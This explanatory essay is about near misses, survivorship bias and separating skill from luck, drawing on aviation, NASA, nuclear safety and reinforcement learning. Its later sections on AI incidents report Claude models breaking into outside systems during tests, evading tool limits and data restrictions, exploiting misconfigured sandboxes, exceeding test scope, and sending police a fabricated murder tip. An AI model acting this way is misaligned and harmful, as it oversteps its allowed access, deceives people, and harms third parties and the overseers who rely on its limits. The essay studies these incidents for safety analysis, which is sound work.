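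Survivorship bias remains a problem when somebody selects the survivors. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, since the researcher would have found living centenarians whatever they ate. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, it would be very good evidence. An agent looking back over its own unbroken record of 1,000 deletions is more like the second case, and can treat its survival as some evidence of safety. The reviewer can't treat the 991 surviving logs this way, because any logs available to review would have survived.

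Evidence that the harm could not have erased can correct for this bias. For asteroid impacts, Ćirković and colleagues suggest using craters on the Moon, where erosion is far slower than on Earth. But scientists can't yet date enough of these craters precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual period about four billion years ago. For exploding stars, astronomers can count explosions in other galaxies.

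Outside data can also give a weaker answer if it replaces good evidence instead of adding to it. To avoid relying on Earth's survival as evidence, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the ages of planets to estimate that physical disasters that destroy a whole region of space are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas gets a higher minimum, 4.5 billion years, just from the 13.7 billion years that have passed without such a disaster here.

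For AI agents, outside data is much easier to get. A developer can list every run before it starts, on a system the agent can't access. The list has to exist before any logs are lost. The reviewer would then know that 1,000 runs had begun and nine logs were missing. Someone would still have to find out what happened in those nine runs, since logs also disappear for harmless reasons.

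## Near misses as evidence about risk

If an agent deletes a folder that has no backup and nobody happens to want the files, the deletion will be recorded as harmless even in a complete list of the agent's runs. Yet it came much closer to destroying someone's work than deleting a folder with a good backup would have. It was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, partly by chance. Near misses are easy to mistake for successes, but they usually happen more often than the harms they resemble, so they can reveal a risk before anyone is harmed.

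Industries define "near miss" differently. The International Civil Aviation Organization, quoted in a Georgetown University article, counts any event short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". Woodier and colleagues reviewed research on the chemical, rail, shipping and aviation industries and found that these industries rarely used the term "near miss", and that people disagreed about whether "close call" and "precursor" meant the same thing.

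The aviation definition covers events whether a safeguard or luck kept them harmless. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder that has no backup. If it looks for a backup, finds none and stops, the check has worked as intended. If it deletes the folder without checking and nobody wants the files, only luck has prevented a loss. Both runs show that backups can be missing, but only the second shows a fault in how the agent works.

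### Two readings of the same event

Suppose an audit finds that an agent deleted a folder that had no backup, and nobody has asked for the files. One reader might conclude that such deletions are fairly safe even without a backup. Another might conclude that backups are missing more often than anyone thought. In *Close encounters*, a short article on how people prepare for disasters, Dillon calls an event that people interpret in the first way a resilient near miss, and one they interpret in the second way a vulnerable near miss.

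Both readers have a point. A loss requires a missing backup and a user who wants the files, so its probability is the product of the two probabilities. The near miss is evidence that backups go missing and that people don't need the files. The risk estimate should rise if the agent knew less about how often backups go missing, and fall if it knew less about how often people need the files.

In the table below, the agent starts with a 5% chance that a backup is missing and a 20% chance that someone will need the files. It updates both with the beta rule, treating the 20% as an estimate based on ten earlier cases.

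| Evidence behind the 5% | Chance of a missing backup after the near miss | Chance that someone needs the files | Risk of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases | 9.5% | 18.2% | rises from 1% to 1.7% |
| 2,000 cases | 5.05% | 18.2% | falls from 1% to 0.92% |

After a near miss, an agent that knew little about the backups should raise its estimate of the risk, while one that already knew how often they fail should lower its estimate slightly. But an agent that records only whether a loss occurred will lower its estimate in both cases.

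### Spacecraft, storms and oil wells

People tend to find near misses reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission ended in success, a near miss or failure. As Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen describe the story in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, the manager, Chris, is short of time and skips a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. In the successful version, the craft works normally. In the near miss and the failure, the flaw causes a problem after launch, and the craft can still send back its data only if the sun happens to be in the right position.

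Participants gave Chris similar ratings after the near miss and the success, and significantly different ones after the failure. Chris made the same choices in every version, so the similar ratings aren't a mistake. The outcome bias is the difference in ratings between the near miss and the failure, since only the sun's position differed between those two versions. Dillon and Tinsley worry that an organisation that classifies the near miss as a success never asks Chris about the skipped review, even though it now knows that the flaw was real.

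Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses lead people to take more risk. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. On one day the forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving carried a 38% risk of disaster. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, in which the rover had come through storms undamaged. According to the *Harvard Business Review* article, three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

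This could be sensible updating. If the rover had survived three storms, each with a supposed 40% risk of failure, the chance of surviving all three would have been only 22% (0.6³), which is a mild reason to suspect that 40% is too high. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggested that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon later proposed that a near miss changes how dangerous an event feels, or how bad people imagine its consequences would be, more than how likely they think it is. If so, correcting the percentage in a warning may not change what people do.

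Describing a near miss differently might change how people respond to the risk. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about whether to evacuate before a hurricane, whether to take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and how to handle the hazards of deep-water oil drilling, using participants whose real experience of such hazards varied. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk. This effect weakened, and people took more precautions, when they could recognise the near miss as a disaster that almost happened.

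Dillon and Tinsley (2015) looked for the reason in a later pair of experiments, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*. In the first, they told some participants about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm. These participants were less likely to protect themselves than either those who heard nothing about past storms or those who heard about a near miss with vivid signs of damage. General appetite for risk was much the same in every group, but those who heard about the harmless near miss were more optimistic, which partly explained their choices.

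These were mostly decisions about imagined hazards, and people facing a real one may behave differently. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation had only a minor effect on their decisions. If any harmless outcome encourages complacency, this one should have, although a needless evacuation isn't quite the same as a lucky escape.

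The more alarming description is not necessarily the right one. If two groups face the same odds but choose differently because of the wording, at least one group is giving the wording too much weight. A reader could work out the risk without relying on either description if the record included the missing backup, the fact that nobody needed the files, and how often each of these happens.

Airlines show a similar pattern in practice. The Georgetown article describes a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of American carriers between 1990 and 2007, which found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses with obvious dangers, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious harm. An article for safety professionals from the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA) offers an explanation. Most people have never had a serious accident, so their experience suggests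 that precautions are unnecessary, and a near miss looks like another false alarm.

### How NASA got used to damage

In January 1986 hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets, and all seven crew members died. The design allowed no erosion of the rubber O-rings that sealed these joints, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and after several later flights. Each time the joint had held. Tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and engineers came to accept some erosion as normal.

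The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting risks, whereas many people believed that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. After each flight with damage, they reviewed the evidence, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, which made the same damage easier to accept next time. The standard moved a little at each step, so nobody had to make a decision that looked reckless to colleagues.

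The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, attacked the reasoning behind these reviews. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because one ring had eroded only a third of the way to the point of failure. Feynman replied that the rings should not have eroded at all and that erosion was "a clue that something was wrong." Nobody understood the process well enough to predict how deep the next erosion would go.

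The near misses also contained information that nobody extracted in time. On the night before *Challenger* launched in near-freezing temperatures, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the cold would stiffen the rings. The discussion focused on flights with damage, some of which had taken place in warm weather. The commission later included the undamaged flights and counted damage on three of the 20 flights at 19°C or warmer and on all four at 17°C or colder.

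In February 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven people. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and broke a hole in the left wing. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, yet the accident board found that foam had come loose on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. A few months before that launch, a large piece from the same part of another flight's tank had hit a booster, and NASA had continued flying. Over the years, NASA staff had come to regard foam strikes mainly as a maintenance problem.

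Both histories look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, because shuttles flew with many known faults and most of those faults never destroyed a shuttle. Accepting a departure from the design can be reasonable if engineers understand why it does no harm. They knew that the O-ring joint had held, but not why the erosion varied. Fifty missing backups without a complaint would be reassuring if the folders held only temporary files that a program could recreate. If nobody knows what the folders held, the next one could easily contain someone's thesis.

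According to a Newswise article on the airline study, Madsen recommends looking for this drift directly by concentrating on events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that people now accept as normal because they happen so often.

### Reports from pilots

The person who made the mistake may be the only one who knows about a near miss, and that person has reasons to keep quiet. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn TWA's.

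The American government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report things that went wrong. NASA analysts read the reports, remove identifying details, and send out alerts about urgent hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but doesn't operate it, because pilots would be reluctant to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences.

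People who file reports also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine or suspend someone who sent NASA a report within ten days. The immunity covers only inadvertent violations, and excludes accidents, crimes and people whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

This arrangement separates learning from blame. A pilot who admits a mistake can alert other crews to a confusing chart, which may be far more useful than a fine. The immunity has to be limited, since pilots who could escape any penalty by filling in a form would have less reason to be careful.

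Unlike pilots, software agents have trajectories that can record what they did whether or not they report it, though someone still has to read them. A company that finds a near miss in its logs faces much the same choice as a pilot deciding whether to report one, because publishing it helps others but may invite criticism or a lawsuit.

### How close a reactor came

Pilots' reports can identify a hazard without showing how likely it was to end in disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that likelihood for nuclear power stations in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, set up in 1979. For each serious event, analysts calculate the probability of severe damage to the reactor core, given what had already failed.

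Analysts start with an event tree, a diagram of the ways in which a fault could lead to core damage. At each branch, a safeguard either works or fails. They mark the safeguards that failed in the real event as failed. They give the others their usual chances of failing, even though those safeguards worked on the day.

Suppose a station loses power from the grid and one of its two diesel generators doesn't start. The other generator does, and nothing is damaged. If such a generator normally fails 4% of the time, and the crew would fail to restore power by other means 10% of the time, the conditional probability of core damage is:

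4% × 10% = 0.4%

The result of the calculation depends on how far the accident progressed. If a station's second generator failed but its crew restored power, analysts would in practice count that failure as part of the event. If they instead treated the second generator's failure as a matter of chance, the result would be the same as for a station whose second generator started, analysed the same way. They don't treat the last safeguard as perfectly reliable just because it worked.

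The regulator counts an event as a precursor if the probability of it leading to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. No accident followed, but the regulator put the probability of core damage from this and other faults present at the time at about 0.6%.

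An earlier event at the same station shows how ignoring a precursor can lead to a serious accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, while misleading instruments led operators to cut back the emergency water supply. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators identified the problem after about 20 minutes. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, at close to full power, and operators there made the same mistake but took much longer to correct it. About half of the core melted. After the first event, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors had recommended clearer instructions, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received them.

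The estimates depend on how accurate and complete the event tree is. If both generators share a tank of contaminated fuel, the failure of one makes the failure of the other much more likely. If the chance of that second failure is 50%, the result in the example rises from 0.4% to 5%. An analyst also can't assign a probability to a sequence of events that nobody has thought of.

### Ten missing backups

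The same method works for the agent that deletes old folders. Suppose it makes 200 unchecked deletions, and an audit of the backup system then finds that ten of the folders had no backup. Nobody has lost anything yet. Suppose also that users later need 20% of deleted files. The risk of a loss per deletion is then:

10/200 × 20% = 5% × 20% = 1%

Counting only losses gives a risk estimate of 0/200, so the agent would carry on without checking for backups. The estimate from near misses is well above the agent's break-even point of 0.2%, so it should start checking.

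The clean record isn't surprising. With ten missing backups and a 20% chance that each folder matters, none of the ten folders would matter about 11% of the time (0.8^10). At a 1% risk of loss per deletion, the agent would need about 1,000 deletions to see ten losses. It has already seen ten missing backups in 200 deletions, without ten people losing their work.

That advantage depends on several assumptions:

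- **The audit finds every missing backup.** A corrupt backup that looks complete would make the estimate too low.
- **The 20% is right.** It could come from the other 190 folders, if users asked to restore 38 of them. The auditor also has to wait long enough for such requests to arrive.
- **Files without a backup are as likely to be needed as the rest.** They may be scratch files that nobody bothered to protect, or this week's work that the system hadn't copied yet. If users need only 4% of them, the risk is exactly 0.2%. If they need half, it is 2.5%.
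- **The failures are separate, and the future resembles the past.** If one full disk caused all ten failures, fixing it may remove most of the risk.
- **Nothing else would save the files.** A colleague's copy would make some losses harmless.

Even if the failures are independent, ten in 200 is consistent with a true rate of missing backups from about 2.4% to 9%. If users need their files 20% of the time, the risk of a loss is between about 0.5% and 1.8%. That whole range is above the break-even point, so the agent can decide to check without knowing the risk precisely. The ten harmless results are also evidence about how often users need their files. Adding them to the other 190 lowers that rate from 20% to 19% (38 in 200), which lowers the estimated risk only from 1% to 0.95%.

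### Minor accidents and major ones

Estimating a risk from near misses requires knowing how many there were. Gray (2018), in *The Sociology of Near Misses*, recommends studying everyday close calls instead of starting from harmful outcomes, but also discusses how difficult such data are to collect. Near misses are especially hard to count from voluntary reports, because the share that people report can change. If 1,000 events happen in one year and people report 10% of them, there are 100 reports. If 750 happen the next year and people report 20%, there are 150 reports, a rise of half even though events fell by a quarter. NASA warns that the reports it collects from pilots can't show how common a problem is. A manager who rewards a department for having few reports may just discourage its staff from reporting.

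A more fundamental dispute is about how small accidents relate to large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a claim that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers still quote this ratio, and many people took it to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion.

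The safety engineer Fred Manuele has pointed out that nobody can now check the records behind Heinrich's figures. A much larger study by Frank Bird in 1969 found a different ratio, with ten minor injuries and 600 incidents without visible injury or damage for each serious injury. There is also no reason to expect one ratio to fit every hazard. A fall from a roof is much more likely to kill than a slip on a wet floor. In the backup example, users need 20% of the files, so there are five missing backups for each expected loss. For temporary files that users need 2% of the time, there would be 50.

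Minor accidents can also have different causes from disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Better boots and handrails reduce falls, but they don't prevent a tower from being overfilled with flammable liquid. A developer could make the same mistake by judging an agent's safety from the number of small errors it makes. If most of these are misnamed files, halving their number is weak evidence that the agent has become less likely to delete a company's database.

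This objection applies strongly to adding unlike events together, but less so to precursor analysis. A missing backup belongs to the same sequence as the loss it could lead to, and the analyst estimates the probability of the remaining step separately instead of borrowing a ratio from another industry. The method still doesn't cover disasters that arise in other ways, so a lack of near misses can't show that an agent is safe.

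### AI incidents without harm

Laws on AI incidents mostly define them by the harm they cause. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of legal protections for fundamental rights. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. A missing backup that caused no such harm would fall outside the definition.

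California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes slightly further. It requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state, normally within 15 days. Three involve actual injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth applies even if no harm occurs, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The state can keep the reports out of public-records requests, but the law has no equivalent of the immunity that pilots receive.

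New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, used a broader definition. It included events such as a critical failure of a developer's controls or a model acting without a user's request, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This is close to the nuclear regulator's idea of a precursor. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

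The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Its public monitor collects news reports and sorts them into these categories. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems, and bases its label on this access having actually happened. Because the monitor relies on news reports, it can include only near misses that someone has made public.

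### The false murder tip

Companies can publish more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, released on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

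Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a message through a Philadelphia police form, saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police said that the tip was flagged as spam and that nobody passed it on for investigation.

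A spam filter happened to stop Claude's false tip from reaching a detective, much as the file-deleting agent happens to delete a folder nobody wants. Nothing in Claude's choice made the message more likely to be filtered, and inventing an eyewitness account for a murder inquiry would have been just as bad a decision if a detective had read it. An analyst using the nuclear regulator's method would ask how often a false tip gets past the filter, and how often one that does wastes an investigator's time or casts suspicion on an innocent person. The gap in the instructions matters too, because it could lead to false reports on other sites that have no spam filter.

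Anthropic judged these cases by the behaviour itself as well as by the results. It considered them much less severe, from the standpoint of alignment and security, than the break-ins it had reported earlier. Although their impact was small, it treated them as warnings and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such actions.

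The tip also shows how long a near miss can go unnoticed. Claude sent it on July 18, and Anthropic found it in its own logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Police called the delay "unacceptable".

More serious events had also been hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had entered outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as serious. Before the second search, the number of known incidents depended partly on how thoroughly Anthropic had looked.

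A useful incident rate needs a count of the runs in which the harm was possible. Dividing four incidents by 481 million runs would give a tiny but nearly meaningless rate, since most of those runs probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a more useful rate from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 10% to 36%. The rate also applies only to similar conditions, because the test ran without the safeguards against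 hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a scan of recent tests for faults in the company's sandboxes, the closed environments that should keep a model away from real systems. The scan found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, none of which led to a compromise of an outside system. Faults of this general kind can be the first step towards real harm even though these did not cause any, since a misconfiguration had also connected Claude to the open internet in all four of the earlier break-ins. How worrying the new faults are depends on what each one allowed the model to reach, and on whether anything besides luck would have stopped it.

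## Separating an action's effect from chance in reinforcement learning

An analyst who studies a near miss estimates how much luck it took to avoid harm. A reinforcement learning algorithm has to make a similar estimate for every run in training, usually from little more than a numerical reward. Working out how much each action contributed to a later reward is called credit assignment. Chance makes it hard, because a reward can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions.

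### Policy gradients, baselines and advantages

An agent's policy gives each available action a probability. A policy gradient algorithm runs the agent, adds up the rewards that came after each action, and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high total become more likely. That total is the return. (Many algorithms count distant rewards for slightly less, a detail that the examples below leave out.) The simplest such algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. After each action, it changes the policy's parameters as follows:

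change = step size × return × direction that makes the action more likely

In mathematical terms, that direction is the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability.

Suppose an agent chooses between action A, which gives a reward of 1, and action B, which gives 0. The weather then adds or subtracts 10, with equal chance, whichever action the agent chose. A is always better by 1, but if the agent tries each action once, on different days, B will come out ahead 25% of the time, because B may get good weather (a return of 10) while A gets bad weather (−9). Averaging over more tries reduces this error slowly. After 100 tries of each action, B's average would still be higher about 22% of the time, and it takes about 770 tries of each to reduce this to 2.5%. If the agent could subtract the weather's effect from each return, it would see 1 for A and 0 for B, and one try of each would be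 enough.

The same noise affects policy gradient algorithms. Suppose the policy starts at 50% for each action and depends on a single number, the preference for A. The standard REINFORCE update multiplies half the return by the step size, then adds the result to this preference if the policy chose A or subtracts it if the policy chose B. The algorithm can first subtract an amount called a baseline from the return. The table shows the adjustment towards A after each possible run for three baselines, leaving out the step size.

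| Action and weather | Return | No baseline | Baseline of 0.5 | Baseline that includes the weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 11 | +5.5 | +5.25 | +0.25 |
| A, bad | −9 | −4.5 | −4.75 | +0.25 |
| B, good | 10 | −5 | −4.75 | +0.25 |
| B, bad | −10 | +5 | +5.25 | +0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

On average, all three versions move the policy towards A by the correct amount. Without a baseline, though, half the adjustments go the wrong way, and each one is about twenty times as large as the average adjustment.

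The usual baseline is the return the agent could expect before acting, which is 0.5 here. The return minus this baseline estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better the action does on average than the policy's usual mix of choices. The advantage is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Subtracting the baseline doesn't distort learning, because the baseline is the same whichever action the agent takes and its effects on the preference for A cancel out on average.

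The usual baseline hardly helps in this example, because the average return is already close to zero. It would help much more if the reward for both actions were 100 higher, because without a baseline the algorithm would then strongly reinforce whichever action the agent had just taken.

The baseline in the last column is 10.5 in good weather and −9.5 in bad weather. With this baseline, every run moves the policy by exactly the right amount. An ordinary baseline can include the weather if the agent sees it before choosing, but if the weather becomes known only later, the algorithm needs a baseline that uses information from after the action.

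### Using what becomes known later

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues developed such a baseline in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their example, Alice is learning football and joins a game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an ordinary baseline would be 0, because Alice didn't know how good Megan was and could only guess that her team had an even chance of winning. The algorithm would then reinforce everything Alice did, including her mistakes. A baseline that took account of Megan's ability would be close to +1, so Alice's actions would get almost no credit for the win.

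This is fair because Alice didn't make Megan a good player. If Megan had scored only because of Alice's passes, a baseline that included Megan's performance would take away credit that Alice had earned. Mesnard and colleagues state this condition precisely. A baseline can use any later information that doesn't help identify which action the agent took, once the agent's situation is known. If the condition holds, the adjustments are still correct on average, and the estimates of advantage are at least as precise as before.

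Breaking the condition can reverse what an agent learns. In the earlier example, an agent can skip a backup check before deleting a folder. Compared with checking, a harmless skip earns 10 units, and the one skip in 100 that destroys someone's work loses 4,990. Suppose the agent skips half the time and, to allow for bad luck, the baseline depends on whether anyone lost files. Files can be lost only if the agent skipped the check, so a loss shows that it skipped. After a loss, the baseline would be −4,990, and the skip would not be penalized. When nobody lost files, the baseline would be about 5, halfway between skipping and checking. Each harmless skip would then count as 5 better than expected, and each check as 5 worse. The algorithm would learn to skip the check, although skipping is 40 units worse on average.

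An audit could supply information that meets the condition. For every folder, checked or not, it would have to establish whether a backup existed and whether anyone later needed the files. Neither fact depends on the agent's choice. The baseline would then be −2,495 for the 1% of folders where skipping leads to a loss and 5 for the rest. Skipping would get an average credit of −20, which is correct because skipping averages −40 and the whole policy averages −20.

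A designer can sometimes choose by hand what information a baseline includes. Mesnard and colleagues mention baselines that include an opponent's private observations in the computer game StarCraft II. Their method learns what to include. One neural network summarises the rest of the trajectory so as to predict the return, and another is trained to predict the agent's action from the summary. Training penalises the summary to the extent that these action predictions are accurate.

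In one test, the agent had to match a number between −10 and 10, with random noise in its reward. As the noise grew, an ordinary policy gradient did far worse, while the new method was mostly unaffected. But with very little noise, the new method did worse than it should have. Its summaries still contained traces of the action, so it attributed to chance part of a result that the agent had fully controlled. When Mesnard and colleagues weakened the penalty on these traces, performance collapsed. They compare the extreme case to learned helplessness, in which all actions seem equivalent because every result looks like luck.

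In a harder test, as in many practical tasks, an important early action had little visible effect on the total reward. The agent could pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second, and open a door in the third for 1 point if it had the key. In each run, the apples were worth either 1 or 10 points each, so their total of up to 10 or 100 points could far exceed the reward for the door. A standard algorithm needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the new method learned to open it quickly and consistently.

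### Dividing a return into skill and luck

An alternative to a better baseline is to work out how much of each return came from chance. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, begin with two people who each buy a lottery ticket. Only one wins, but both made choices with the same expected reward. To separate the choice from the draw, they treat the environment as a second player, called nature, who decides what happens after each of the agent's actions. Any return then has three parts:

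return = expected return at the start + the agent's advantages + nature's advantages

Nature's advantage at each step is the value of the situation that followed, minus the average value of the situations that could have followed. In the weather example, choosing A in bad weather gives −9 = 0.5 + 0.5 − 10. The agent's choice was slightly better than average and added 0.5, while the bad weather subtracted 10.

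For the agent that skips the backup check half the time, the same sum gives:

- harmless skip: 10 = −20 − 20 + 50
- skip that destroys someone's work: −4,990 = −20 − 20 − 4,950

The skill part is −20 in both cases, so it comes close to a numerical measure of decision quality. It matches decision quality only if the calculation describes the agent's situation using only what the agent could observe. If the calculation included the hidden state of the backup, the skill part would penalize the agent for something it couldn't have known.

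An action's advantage is also relative to the policy's usual behaviour. If an agent always skipped the check, its expected return at the start would be −40, and each skip would have an advantage of 0. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have to compare that agent with one that checks, because the advantages alone would not reveal it.

In most environments, the probabilities of an action's possible results are unknown, so Pan and Schölkopf train a neural network to estimate them. The network sorts the possible results into a limited set of codes and learns how probable each code is. If those probabilities are wrong, the method will attribute some effects of chance to the action, or the reverse.

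### Replaying a run with a different action

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) measures an action's effect by rerunning a trajectory in a simulator with some of the actions replaced and comparing the results. The new run keeps the same chance events wherever it still matches the old one. In one example, a coin flip adds 0 or 100 to the return and the agent's action adds 0 or 1. The coin causes most of the variation in returns, but if it lands the same way in both runs, the difference between their returns is exactly the effect of the action.

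When several actions jointly affect the reward, the method divides the credit using Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. An action's share is the difference that replacing it makes, averaged over the possible orders of replacing the actions. If an agent must both fetch a key and open a door to earn a reward of 1, and would otherwise have done neither, each action gets half. Li and colleagues prove that training on these shares leads to the same best policy as training on the original rewards.

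They test whether credit assignment methods can distinguish skill from luck in a small environment with two branches. The agent's first action picks the branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin flip determines the reward and the last action has no effect. They argue that a good method should give the last action on the luck branch no credit, and should give the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. Of the methods they compared, only theirs did both. Ordinary advantages correctly gave the last action on the luck branch no credit, but the learned hindsight baseline of Mesnard and colleagues did give it credit.

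Ordinary advantages fail on the first action because Li and colleagues scored the methods for an agent that acts at random. That agent gets the last action right half the time, so both branches are worth 0.5 and neither choice has an advantage, which is arguably correct for such an agent. The skill branch becomes better only once the agent has learned the right last action, and the advantage would then reflect that.

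In training, on a version with 100 steps and no added noise, several other methods did as well as the new method or better. When Li and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method beat all the others, and both REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, failed. An earlier hindsight method failed even without noise. It judges an action by how much more likely the action looks given how the run ended, and both branches ended with the same observation.

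In a separate environment, only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The new method found the best policy every time, while REINFORCE found it about 58% of the time and PPO about 5%. These environments are tiny and were chosen to show the problems that the method addresses. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen point, and it assumes that chance acts independently at each step. If one corrupt backup job affected many folders, the simulator would have to track that job.

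This method wouldn't measure decision quality even with a perfect simulator. The table shows three ways of assigning credit, applied to the agent that skips the backup check half the time.

| What happened after the skip | Return compared with checking | Return minus ordinary baseline | Comparison with the same folder replayed | Agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm (99%) | 10 | +30 | +5 | −20 |
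| Loss (1%) | −4,990 | −4,970 | −2,495 | −20 |
| Average | −40 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

All three are right on average, but replaying the run still rewards a harmless skip. Keeping chance the same removes luck that would have affected any action equally, such as the weather. It doesn't remove the effect of a missing backup, which matters only if the agent skips the check. The method measures what the skip caused in that run, and in 99 runs out of 100 the skip only saved 10 units. The final column is the same for lucky and unlucky skips, but nobody can calculate it without already knowing the 1% risk.

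### Taking card luck out of poker scores

Luck in poker is large enough to hide who played better, but it is easier to remove from the results because the odds are known exactly. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes an 80,000-hand match between four professionals and a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was on the edge of statistical significance.

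AIVAT is a method for scoring players rather than training them. After each card, it takes the hand's estimated value averaged over all the cards that could have come, subtracts the estimated value after the card that did come, and adds the difference to the player's score as a correction. Suppose one card in five would make a hand worth 12 chips and any other card would make it worth −0.5, for an average of 2. If the good card comes and the player wins 15 chips, the correction is 2 − 12 = −10 and the score is 5. After any other card, the correction is +2.5. The corrections average zero (0.2 × −10 + 0.8 × 2.5), so over many hands they give no player an advantage.

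This holds even if the estimated values are poor, because the average uses the true odds of each card. Poor estimates remove less of the luck. AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for a program's own random choices, since the program's developers know the probabilities it used. AIVAT also averages over the other private cards the program could have held, given what the opponent did.

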